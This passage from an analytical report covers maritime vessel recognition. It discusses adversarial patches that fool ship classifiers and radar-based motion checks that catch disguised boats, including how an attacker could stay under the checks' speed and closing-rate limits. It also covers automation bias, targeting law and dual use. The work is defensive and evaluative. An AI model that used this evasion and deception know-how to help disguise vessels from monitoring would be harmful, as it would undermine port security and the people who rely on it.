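All of these attacks created false ships rather than hiding real ones or changing their type, so the study does not measure protection against suppression or relabelling. If a patch removed a real ship from the camera's report, the scoring rule could work against the defender, because the ship's radar contact would fail a check and lose confidence. A presence check would instead raise an alarm over the same disagreement. The Plymouth system keeps low-scoring contacts and shows their scores to a remote operator, who could still investigate. Software that dropped every low-scoring contact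 would remove the ship's radar contact as well.

A warship posing as a merchant ship of similar length might pass all three checks if it broadcast a matching identity. The system also depends on radar being hard to deceive. It takes 0.28 seconds to analyse a scene, compared with 0.10 seconds for the detectors alone. That delay is trivial when the other ship is many minutes away, but it could matter on a boat with a weaker computer.

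### Whether a ship moves like its label

A class-motion check is meant to catch disguised boats that pass a presence check. The idea comes from research on driving. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues give the example of software that mistakes the car ahead for a person. If the supposed person keeps pace with fast traffic, the label is probably wrong.

Their check caught up to 99% of patch attacks while raising false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary objects. Detection fell to 85.6% when attackers knew about the check and adapted to it. In simulation, detection returned to 99% when the researchers added measurements such as the car's own speed. In trials with patterns displayed on a screen or projected, the check caught 43 of 45 attacks.

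The basic motion check takes an object's movement from the same camera that supplies its label, so one attack can falsify both. *FlyTrap* (2025), which attacked camera-based tracking systems, found that this check caught only 2.8% of cases under one version of its attack. That is lower than the check's normal false-alarm rate, so an alarm was practically no evidence of an attack.

Reifschneider therefore takes the label from the camera and the movement from radar. The label selects two limits, one on speed and one on closing rate, which is how quickly the boat's distance to the protected site shrinks:

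closing rate = (earlier distance − later distance) / time between the two measurements

A boat that goes from 4 nautical miles away to 3.5 in two minutes has a closing rate of 15 knots. A boat passing the site at the same speed can have a closing rate near zero. If S is the boat's speed, R its closing rate and c the camera's label, the combined check raises a flag when

S > speed limit for c, or R > closing-rate limit for c

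S and R are values near the top of the range over several minutes, rather than the highest readings, so that the check does not react to one faulty measurement. The check works the same way whether the false label comes from a rebuilt hull, a coat of paint or a computed pattern.

There is no public collection of radar tracks from hostile boats, so Reifschneider could not train a model to recognise their movements. He set the limits from harmless traffic alone, aiming for each check to flag about 5% of harmless approaches. This also prevented him from tuning the limits to the attacks he was about to simulate.

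### Real voyages with simulated attacks at the end

Reifschneider tested the checks with AIS data from the US coast for the first week of June 2023, covering 153,811 voyages by 30,053 vessels. He chose berths and anchored ships in five port regions as protected sites. He cut off a harmless vessel's recorded approach at a chosen distance from the site and attached a simulated run towards the site at constant speed. He also added small irregularities in position, speed and course taken from real tracks.

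The joined track contains a real crew's ordinary approach, followed by an attack that starts at a known moment. Any flag before that moment is a false alarm, and testers can compare any later flag with the check's output on the original harmless voyage.

The table covers direct runs that began within four nautical miles of the site, by boats that the camera had supposedly labelled "recreational".

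| Check | Harmless approaches flagged (all types) | Runs at 15 knots | Runs at 20 knots | Runs at about 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.8% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 96.2% |
| Closing rate | 4.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Either of the two | 4.9% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Closing rate, same limit for every label | 5.1% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% |
| Best statistical model tested | 5.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 94.1% |

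At 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of the attacks and the speed check flagged about 12%. Most of the speed check's flags also appeared on the original harmless voyages, so it detected almost no attacks at these speeds.

The difference arises because many pleasure boats pass a berth at speed but few approach one that fast. A speed limit loose enough to tolerate ordinary boating lets a 20-knot attack through, while the limit on closing rate can be much tighter.

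When Reifschneider gave every type of ship the same closing-rate limit, the class-motion check's detection rate fell by only three to five percentage points. Most of the protection against these direct runs therefore came from measuring movement relative to the site rather than from the camera's label. The label mainly reduced false alarms. With a shared limit, the check flagged 12 of 151 harmless ferry approaches, because ferries normally head for their berths at speed.

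More elaborate models did worse than the two simple limits. The best, which looks for unusual combinations of many measurements, found about 80% of the attacks at 15 to 20 knots, and the other kinds of model found 12% or less. A boat heading for a berth at 20 knots may look ordinary on most measurements, so a model that combines them all can fail to detect the abnormal one.

Each detection percentage is based on about 100 simulated runs, but all the runs in this test came from fewer than 60 recorded voyages. Several runs often share a voyage, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 independent runs.

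### How many alerts a port would get

The combined check flagged 37 of 757 harmless approaches, or 4.9%. Recreational craft, the group that a fast attack boat would most plausibly imitate, accounted for 31 of these false alarms. The check flagged 12.3% of the 253 recreational craft, but only six of the other 504 vessels, or about 1%.

Suppose 200 recreational boats approach a port:

200 × 0.123 ≈ 25 alerts

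The 12.3% comes from a limited sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 17%, so the true number among the 200 boats could be from 18 to 34. If one of the 200 is hostile and the check has a 95% chance of catching it, only about one alert in 27 is for that boat.

Whether staff can cope depends on how quickly the boats arrive. Over a month, 25 alerts would be fewer than one a day. If all 200 boats arrived within twelve hours on a sunny Saturday, staff would get an alert about every half hour. They might manage to turn a second camera towards each flagged boat, but they probably could not send a patrol boat every time.

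The number of false alarms also depends on location. Reifschneider based his simulated attacks on harmless voyages that all came fairly close to a site. On these voyages, the speed check raised false alarms 16% of the time and the closing-rate check 31%, so a berth beside a busy marina could get many more than 25 alerts. He recommends setting the limits from local traffic and reporting false alarms separately for each type of vessel, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one type.

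### What it costs an attacker to avoid the checks

An attacker who knows about the checks can try to stay below the limits on both speed and closing rate. In the simulations, some slower and less direct approaches escaped detection almost every time. Fast, indirect approaches worked less well because the speed check caught boats that the closing-rate check missed.

A boat that avoids both motion checks therefore takes longer to arrive. This helps the port only if it has another defence that benefits from the extra time, such as a patrol, a lookout or a camera that gets a clearer view as the boat comes nearer.

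A flag also has to come early enough for staff to respond. Across the three boat types that Reifschneider simulated, for attacks that began within four nautical miles at speeds typical of the faster boats of each type, the closing-rate check gave a median warning of 2.3 minutes and the speed check 1.1 minutes. For runs labelled recreational that started farther out, at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check gave 15 to 21 minutes. Staff could question a boat by radio or send a patrol in 20 minutes, but in two they may only have time to sound an alarm. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to decide which boats need attention first, but not as grounds for stopping or attacking a boat automatically.

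### What the simulation leaves out

The experiment used AIS data in place of radar throughout, so it left out small boats that do not transmit, the vessels for which a port most needs the check. Owners who fit transponders to their pleasure boats may also use those boats differently from other owners, so the false-alarm rate for all small boats could be higher or lower than 12.3%.

Real radar loses boats behind other ships, breaks one track into several and sometimes reports contacts that do not exist. Reifschneider assumed complete tracks and correct matches with the camera. He did test longer gaps between position reports, which lowered detection by 3 to 5 percentage points for attacks that began nearby and by 10 to 14 points for those that began twelve nautical miles out. Radar updates more often than AIS, which might reduce this loss, but nobody has tested the checks on radar data.

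The simulated boats also changed speed instantly and then held it. A real boat has to accelerate and handles differently in waves, and its operator may react to a patrol. The detection rates are therefore useful for comparing the checks, but not for predicting how many real attacks a port would catch.

Reifschneider did not test the camera and the motion checks together. The ship pictures and the voyages came from separate collections, and he assumed that the camera would give the harmless label. He had no shore pictures labelled "recreational", so he could not test how reliably a shore camera assigns the label his main results depend on.

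### From small boats to warships

An explosive boat has to reach its target, so its closing rate eventually reveals the threat. Closing rate is less useful for detecting a frigate, which can fire missiles from far beyond the range of a port's cameras and may never approach the site. If a frigate does head for a port, its closing rate may look normal, because cargo ships also sail straight to port.

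Speed is a more promising check. A frigate that the camera has labelled "cargo ship" would stand out if it went faster than freighters can. But its captain can easily avoid this by sailing at a freighter's speed if the frigate is not in a hurry.

Checking labels against movement also requires a model that distinguishes types such as tanker, trawler and ferry. The classifiers that FFI attacked labelled ships only as "military" or "civilian", and civilian ships include both slow trawlers and fast ferries. A speed limit high enough for all civilian ships would catch hardly any warships mislabelled as civilian.

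The presence and size checks should work better for large ships than for small boats. A frigate's strong radar echo makes the presence check more dependable, and its size rules out some false labels. A length of 120 metres would clearly contradict the label "fishing boat" but not "merchant ship".

AIS is also more informative about large ships. Reifschneider dismisses checks of transponder history and ship registers for small craft, but a large cargo ship should be transmitting, so a large contact classified as one from camera images deserves a closer look if it isn't. A warship can transmit a false identity, but an analyst can then compare the claimed ship's length and recent port calls with other records.

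A satellite analyst has fewer of these options, because a single image shows where a ship is but not how it has been moving. The analyst would need coastal radar or repeated images to get the ship's track.

The replay method could help identify which comparisons are worth using. Navies hold tracks of their own warships, including many that never appeared on AIS. They could label those tracks "cargo ship" and measure how long each passes for a merchant ship before a check flags it.

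## How a vessel label enters military intelligence and targeting

Human review tends to correct false alarms better than it corrects missed warships, because staff mostly review the contacts that software flags. A trawler labelled "military" usually gets more attention from an analyst, and perhaps later from a patrol and a commander, each of whom may notice the mistake. A frigate that software labels "cargo ship" may escape notice because nobody looks at it again.

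### From a picture to a decision

The table follows a label through a typical chain. Real systems combine or skip some of the steps.

| Step | What could correct a false label | What could entrench it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Another sensor, or another image on a different day | Sensors that follow only ships already marked as suspicious |
| Automated detection | A comparison with radar, AIS or motion | A threshold that hides the model's doubt |
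| Stored track | A record that keeps the image and the probabilities | A record that keeps only the ship's type |
| Cue to an analyst | An analyst who opens the original image | No cue, because the label is harmless |
| Assessment | Evidence that does not depend on the same model | Several reports that all come from one model |
| Decision to follow, board or fire | A closer look, a radio call or a search | Too little time to check |

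Satellites cannot take sharp pictures of the whole sea, so analysts use a broad search to choose which ships to examine more closely, a method called tipping and cueing. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), written by a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gives the example of a container ship that an automated system kept monitoring after signs of suspicious activity. The method saves effort, but if a warship looks ordinary in the first coarse image, satellites may never take the sharp image that would identify it.

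The system on order for five US destroyers covers several of the later steps. According to Naval Today, it will generate machine-readable records of the vessels it detects, which the fleet can share and use to study how ships normally behave. These records are meant to reduce reliance on hand-copied paper logs. That should prevent copying errors, but it could also let a label enter an intelligence database without anyone having looked at the ship.

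A record of the invented grey ship might store only the most likely type, "cargo ship". An analyst who searched the database a month later could not tell that the model had rated the ship as more likely military than civilian. The record could also include the probability of every type, which would take almost no space. The picture takes more space, and ships have limited satellite bandwidth for sending it.

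Babick, a retired naval officer, argues in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that crews should be able to trace a recommendation to its source data and ask what the software left out. This demand is sensible whoever the supplier is, but Babick works for EdgeRunner, a company that sells military AI, so he has an interest in which features navies ask for.

Even when a probability is preserved, it is of limited use if nobody has agreed how to treat it. Pierson writes that US intelligence has little doctrine on confidence scores or on how machine errors carry through into finished analysis. One analyst might write "probable frigate" for a score of 0.6 while another might require 0.9, so a commander could read the same words in two reports based on very different scores.

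The final decision may be to follow a ship, board it or fire on it, and these actions differ in how easily they can be undone. Following a ship takes patrol time but usually produces better pictures. Boarding can settle most doubts, but in peacetime the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only on reasonable suspicion of specific grounds, such as piracy or having no nationality. A model's label of "military" is not one of them. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for its losses. Firing can kill the crew and destroy the evidence that the label was wrong.

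### Several reports from one model

Ships, drones and shore stations that run the same model can make the same mistake about the same vessel. An analyst who doesn't know that they share a model may take their reports as independent confirmation.

In the invented week of 1,000 contacts, a flagged ship has about a 32% chance of being a warship, which is odds of 0.48 to 1. The system flags 95% of warships but only 2% of civilian ships, so a second flag from an unrelated system with the same error rates would raise the odds to

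0.48 × (0.95 / 0.02) ≈ 23

which is a probability of about 96%. But if the second flag comes from a copy of the same model, reacting to the same features of the same trawler, it adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 32%. The analyst would then be almost certain about a ship that is probably civilian.

Naval Today reports that the destroyers will receive software updates remotely, without returning to port. A navy could use these updates to fix a known weakness across the fleet, but a flawed update would spread just as quickly. A second model would be a more useful check on the first if it were trained on different images, since in the Finnish tests of 42 detectors, attacks did less damage when the attacker's model and the target shared no training images.

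Labels can also become training data. The destroyer system will keep collecting data to improve its models, but Naval Today does not report who will label the data or check the labels. Suppose a navy retrained the invented system on ten weeks of the system's own labels without reviewing them. The system would have labelled 95 of 100 warships "military", along with 198 of 9,900 civilian ships. About two-thirds of the ships labelled "military" in the next model's training data would therefore be civilian.

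Staff could fix this by checking the 293 flagged contacts. That would leave only five missed warships among the contacts labelled civilian. But if an attack had cut the share of warships labelled correctly to 50%, there would be 50 missed warships, and the next model would learn to treat similar ships as civilian. Staff would have to check unflagged contacts to find the missed warships. A random sample of 500 would contain only two or three of them, but even one or two would be a reason to look further.

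Pierson describes the opposite problem in US agencies, where approval processes freeze a model and secrecy rules keep its developers from getting the images they need to retrain it. Freezing a model prevents it from being retrained on its own labelling errors, but also from learning to recognise new disguises.

### What people miss on a long watch

Human review works only if the reviewers stay alert. In experiments around 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people missed more signals the longer they kept watch, whether they were looking or listening. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. It can happen because people become worse at telling a signal from the background or more reluctant to report one. In some experiments, reluctance accounted for most of the misses when events came slowly.

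A watch for warships is a slow task of this kind. The invented system raises about 29 flags a week, or roughly one in every six-hour watch. An analyst who has seen only merchant ships all morning may notice something odd about the next ship and still not report it. Supervisors could counter this by mixing in pictures of known warships, and could also measure how many of them the analysts miss.

In practice, military drone operators often work eight-hour shifts, and Babick describes destroyer crews who alternate six hours on watch with six hours off for weeks. Experience may not protect them, judging by the closed-circuit television study that Reifschneider cites.

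Operators may rely less on software as they tire. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, simulated surveillance with several drones and concluded that declining vigilance may be a problem for such missions. They also found that participants relied less on the automation for one task over time. An operator late in a shift may therefore ignore a correct alert as well as miss a ship the software overlooked.

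### Whether people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, for instance by treating a trawler as a warship because the software labels it one. It can also lead them to do nothing because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice from software even when it is good.

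*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

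| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI advice was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The estimates adjust for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, and use only rounds where participants could check the answer by eye. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The higher figures are the ones that apply to a vessel recogniser under attack.

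The study also reports that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, with almost no difference between the groups. This figure probably overstates their distrust. According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the 516 rounds for cadets nearly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). If the analysis did include all of those rounds, the 45% includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The study also cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer, as the paper notes.

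The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser is usually sensible, but good test results can mislead when the system is under attack. FFI's classifiers did well on ordinary photographs before they failed on patterned frigates, so an officer who relied on the earlier result would have accepted the wrong label.

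Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and the two groups it did compare differed in many other ways. An earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) with 9,000 people found that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more, and that the effect levels off as their knowledge grows. A short course might therefore make automation bias worse. Neither experiment tested whether people fail to act when no alert appears, the mistake that a hidden warship or a false civilian label would cause.

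A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

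This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends, though Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study. The experiments compared trust in software with trust in people, so the participants could still have trusted both too much. The finding also suggests that if an analyst copies a model's ship label into a written assessment, the commander may be less suspicious of the label because it arrives as a human judgement.

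In work for the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that people given AI advice may not always consider it. Ignoring the advice can be as deadly as following it, and Kahn and her co-authors cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

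Over-reliance can also come from orders. Early press reports about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants, described operators approving targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. If they are right, training operators would not have solved the problem. The same would be true at sea if a navy ordered its crews to treat every contact with a score above 0.6 as hostile.

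### General-purpose models in military image analysis

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. It appeals to analysts because they can ask about a ship without first training a model to recognise its type. But a model's scores on everyday pictures poorly predict its performance on military ones.

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology and other institutions collected 10,738 military satellite images of vessels, aircraft, vehicles and bases from 24 countries and regions, and used them to test 52 models, including 43 vision-language models. The vision-language models did only moderately well without special training and were weak at locating objects and at complex reasoning about a scene. Ships are only part of the collection, so the overall result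 does not show how often a model would mistake a frigate for a freighter. Newer models may do better.

Results on ships alone are mixed. *Semantic-Aware Ship Detection with Vision-Language Integration* (2025) reports that models matching descriptions to objects in satellite images still don't fully capture a ship's details. In *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026), most models agreed on whether a vessel was visible in drone and boat footage, but smaller models missed people in coarse or distant images. Detecting a ship is easier than telling whether the people on deck are handling nets or weapons, but that detail may show what the ship is doing.

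The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *SAMChat* (2025) tested a large open model on satellite images of military sites. The model identified more of them when asked "Is this a military area?" than when asked to explain the image. The direct question hints at the answer, and the comparison counted only correct answers on military images, so it did not measure false alarms on civilian ones. A model that answers "yes" more readily might also do so for a fishing harbour. An analyst who already suspects that a ship is military could then receive confirmation that comes partly from the wording of the question.

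Some developers use a vision-language model to check a detector's output. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested this on 55 synthetic battlefield videos, passing on only the frames in which the detector was confident. One small vision-language model reasoned well from text but failed to recognise what it was shown. The design could catch some false alarms, but it would not help against suppression, because a ship that the detector misses never reaches the vision-language model.

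High benchmark scores may not prove that a model used the image. A study described in The Decoder found that current benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that reads the image from one that works out the answer from the text. A model can also describe visual evidence that it did not use, so an analyst has less reason to trust a fluent explanation of why a ship is a frigate.

Commercial and openly available models create another problem. Barkley and colleagues used Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. If a navy built a recogniser on such a model, an adversary could start from the same weights, which is much closer to a white-box attack than the navy might expect. Further training on secret pictures would change the model, but perhaps not enough to remove its weaknesses.

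### The case for speed and the case for delay

Pierson thinks the greater danger is that the United States will adopt these systems too slowly. Satellites and drones produce more images than analysts can examine, and rivals are building automated recognition into their command systems. She compares image analysis to radiology, where software can search the scan first and a doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. She thinks institutions apply a higher standard to AI than to human analysts.

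Software can greatly reduce the staff and time that targeting requires. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System, software that combines image recognition with other data. With 20 people, the corps achieved targeting performance comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military reportedly used the system to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. That speed would be valuable to a port with an explosive boat eight minutes away.

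None of these figures measures how often the targets were correct. Pierson admits that targeting needs finer labels than general analysis, because telling a T-72 tank from a T-90 can have legal and political consequences. She adds that models trained on fixed datasets go out of date as an enemy changes its equipment and camouflage.

Russian forces have already tried to confuse recognition software on land. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, published by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory in July 2026, describes Russian trucks painted with stripes for this purpose. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys explained that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. The article does not establish how often the stripes work. Tests on ordinary pictures leave out such deliberate changes to vehicles.

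ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, accepts that autonomy has military value when communications fail, but objects that the same conditions make models least reliable and people most inclined to depend on them. A ship under attack, with its satellite link jammed and its crew exhausted, fits this description. Babick, who favours AI aboard ships, also worries about this situation, because sailors who have stopped practising without the software may be unable to do the job when it fails.

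Critics also object to speed itself. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that people have less room to deliberate when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. One officer reviewing all 50 in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each.

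His larger concern is that even accurate systems could make war more destructive. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often attacked fewer targets than it allows because they could not find or strike them all. Software partly removes that limit. The effect may be smaller at sea, because warships are few and difficult to attack, but a campaign against hundreds of small boats would be closer to his example.

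Speed could also turn a false label into a crisis. If software mistakenly reported that a group of trawlers near a disputed reef included three naval vessels, the navy on the other side might send two frigates, and the trawlers' government might respond by sending its own, bringing real warships to the reef. Sending an aircraft to check the report first might prevent this. Pierson opens with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when photo interpreters found Soviet missiles and the American president had thirteen days to act. She draws a lesson about seeing first, but the crisis is at least as good an argument for using the time gained to check and to negotiate.

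### What the side that fires must do

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects. A warship is a military objective by its nature. A merchant ship becomes one only if its use or purpose contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A correct "cargo ship" label from a recogniser therefore does not establish whether the ship is a lawful target, because that may depend on its cargo.

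The duty of precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea, and the San Remo Manual sets out the duty in more detail, including a requirement to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the incidental harm to civilians would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the time and sensors available. An officer with two minutes could reasonably do less to verify a target than one with twenty minutes, a second camera and a radio, who would find it hard to justify firing on the basis of a label alone.

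Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who are in doubt must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not making a military contribution, though this rule mainly protects civilians and civilian objects on land. The San Remo Manual has a similar presumption for vessels that are exempt from attack, such as small coastal fishing boats, but not for ordinary cargo ships. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

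No treaty specifies how much doubt is too much, so a model's score alone cannot settle the question. A commander who knew only that the hypothetical system labels 95% of warships correctly might have no doubt about a flagged ship, even though most of the ships the system flags are civilian.

Lawyers judge commanders by the information they reasonably had at the time, so firing on a vessel because of a false label is not automatically a crime. But a navy that knows its recogniser is easy to deceive has less excuse for relying on it. Even if an enemy has perfidiously disguised a warship as a fishing boat, the navy has the same duties towards the next fishing boat it encounters.

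### Rules on testing and human judgement

Most current rules were written for weapons, but the software that labels vessels is often not a weapon. The main US policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, dates from 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cited it in May 2026. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt. A camera system that only labels ships for a display probably falls outside the directive, even if an officer later relies on the label to fire. According to Pierson's summary, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasises speed, operational integration and accountable execution.

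International commitments are broader but weaker. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce automation bias, but it is not legally binding. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in a May 2025 negotiating draft on weapons.

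NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, call for AI systems to be traceable, reliable and tested throughout their life cycles, but each ally decides what testing is sufficient. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for testing and human oversight, but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A coast guard's recognition software could fall under the Act if police used it, but a navy's copy would be exempt.

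These rules would allow a navy to test a ship recogniser thoroughly, but few clearly require testing against deliberate deception. The US research agency DARPA has funded two programmes on that problem. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, supported research on defences and produced open software for testing models. Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions to find their weaknesses.

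DARPA started SABER because earlier tests took place in simulations or tidy physical settings. In its programme description, DARPA calls the operational risks to battlefield AI "largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, adds that there is no well-developed way to assess systems already in use, and that an enemy might combine several kinds of attack. DARPA also writes that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, which supports the sceptics at RAND in one respect. But if nobody can test fielded systems properly, the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that they are safe.

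SABER may not answer the question for ships. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* and the solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, both describe the program as covering autonomous ground and aerial systems. SABER's methods could be adapted to a naval camera, but they would still need to be tested on real ships, with salt on the lens and a crew at the end of a six-hour watch.

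## Dual use of vessel recognition and of research on attacking it

A technology or finding is dual-use if it suits both civilian and military purposes, or both protective and harmful ones. Vessel recognition is dual-use because a detector that finds illegal trawlers can also help a navy find ships to attack. Research on attacking recognition systems is also dual-use. DARPA pays researchers to attack military recognition systems so that the armed forces can repair the weaknesses, but an opponent who learned of the findings could use them to hide.

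Restricting a vessel recogniser limits who can monitor ships. Governments can separately restrict research on attacks, which limits who can learn to deceive the people monitoring them. For example, a government could sensibly give coast guards a free recogniser and still keep a working attack on it secret.

### One detector, several users

A ship detector for satellite images may report each ship's position, length and type. That output is the same whether the user wants to inspect the ship, rescue its crew or sink it, but a mistake can do far more harm in some of these uses than in others.

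| Use | Who suffers if the detector misses a ship | Who suffers if it reports the wrong ship |
|---|---|---|
| Fisheries control | Honest fishers, who lose part of their catch | A crew that loses a day to an inspection |
| Rescue | The people in distress | Anyone else who needs the lifeboat |
| Sanctions enforcement | The states that imposed the sanctions | A shipowner whose cargo arrives late |
| Border control | The border agency, and passengers if the boat is unsafe | A crew that a patrol stops without cause |
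| Targeting | The navy's own sailors | The crew of a civilian ship |

A rescue service should accept many false reports to avoid missing one sinking boat, while a navy choosing a target should accept almost none. The developer of a free model can recommend a confidence threshold for each use but cannot enforce it.

Civilian and military uses also differ in how recent the images must be. Each Sentinel-1 satellite covers most coastal waters once every 12 days, and in that time a ship at 10 knots can travel 2,880 nautical miles. Images taken this rarely are good enough to map fishing grounds but useless for aiming a missile. A model trained on them is therefore far from a targeting system, although a navy could retrain it on more recent images from its own satellites.

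### How xView3 linked the Pentagon and fisheries control

The xView3 dataset is a well-documented case of civil and military sharing. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, built it with Global Fishing Watch. In *xView3-SAR*, Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe 991 radar images from Sentinel-1 with 243,018 labelled objects, mostly off Europe and West Africa. They credit funding from the US Defense Department and from partners that include the Coast Guard, a maritime intelligence office and the US ocean agency NOAA.

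The Pentagon needed its civil partner, Global Fishing Watch, for data as well as reputation. People often cannot tell a fishing vessel from another ship in such coarse radar images, so Global Fishing Watch matched the radar detections to AIS broadcasts. It took each ship's type from registers and from a model that recognises fishing by a vessel's movements. Professional annotators also marked ships and fixed structures in 437 of the images, adding many vessels that were not broadcasting.

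The labels separate fishing vessels, other vessels and fixed structures such as wind turbines. They include no military class, so a frigate counts as a non-fishing vessel, just as a tanker does. A navy could use the data to train a model to find ships and estimate their length, but would need other labels to tell warships from other ships.

DIU and Global Fishing Watch then ran a competition on the data from August to November 2021. Global Fishing Watch (2022) reported 1,900 registrants from 67 countries. The winning entry came from Ukraine, and others in the top five came from China, Japan and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Winners had to publish their code to collect the open-source prizes. DIU's *xView Challenge Series* also describes a closed-source track, but the code and trained weights of the top five are public.

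The competition scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The winning model scored 0.77 for finding objects, 0.84 for identifying fishing vessels and 0.53 for finding objects within two kilometres of the shore. If precision and recall were equal, its F1 of 0.77 for finding objects would mean that it missed 23 of every 100 objects and 23 of every 100 reports were false.

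The organisers announced that the winner's overall score was three times that of the government's reference model. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Paolo and colleagues describe the reference model as a starting point for competitors, not a strong baseline. The gain in speed is more convincing, since the winning model processed a full image in about 13 minutes, while a DIU director said a human search takes several hours.

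The organisers planned to feed the models' output into two naval systems by the middle of the 2022 fiscal year. These were Proteus, run by the Naval Research Laboratory, and SeaVision, a US government application that combines ship data from several sources. They said the aim was to help enforce fishing rules. Paolo and colleagues later wrote that governments and private organisations were already using tools based on xView3 against illegal fishing. Neither the organisers nor Paolo and colleagues mention targeting in these accounts.

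SeaVision has since gained other data sources and uses. Schuler (2024) reported a US Navy contract to add commercial satellite images and vessel detections from Planet Labs and a partner. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to 'fingerprint' dark fleets in the Pacific*, SeaVision will also receive Vantor's detections, which the Indian Navy and other partners can use. A Vantor executive told DefenseScoop that "dark" vessels may be involved in illegal fishing, trafficking, sanctions evasion or military activity. The Navy did not respond to DefenseScoop's questions, so this account of the Vantor contract comes from the company selling the service.

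A suspected poacher and a suspected naval auxiliary can therefore appear in the same application, and the same analyst may handle both. This is good evidence that fisheries monitoring and military surveillance share data and displays. It does not show that a model from the fishing competition has ever helped choose a target, or even that SeaVision still uses one.

Civil users also benefited from the arrangement. Kroodsma wrote in *A Radar-Illuminated Ocean Reveals Dark Fleets* that Global Fishing Watch would study the winning model while building its own next model. Outside researchers reused the data to build a fishing detector in *FAD-SAR* (2024). Without military money, a conservation group might have waited years for a dataset of this size.

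### Photographs that hobbyists gave away

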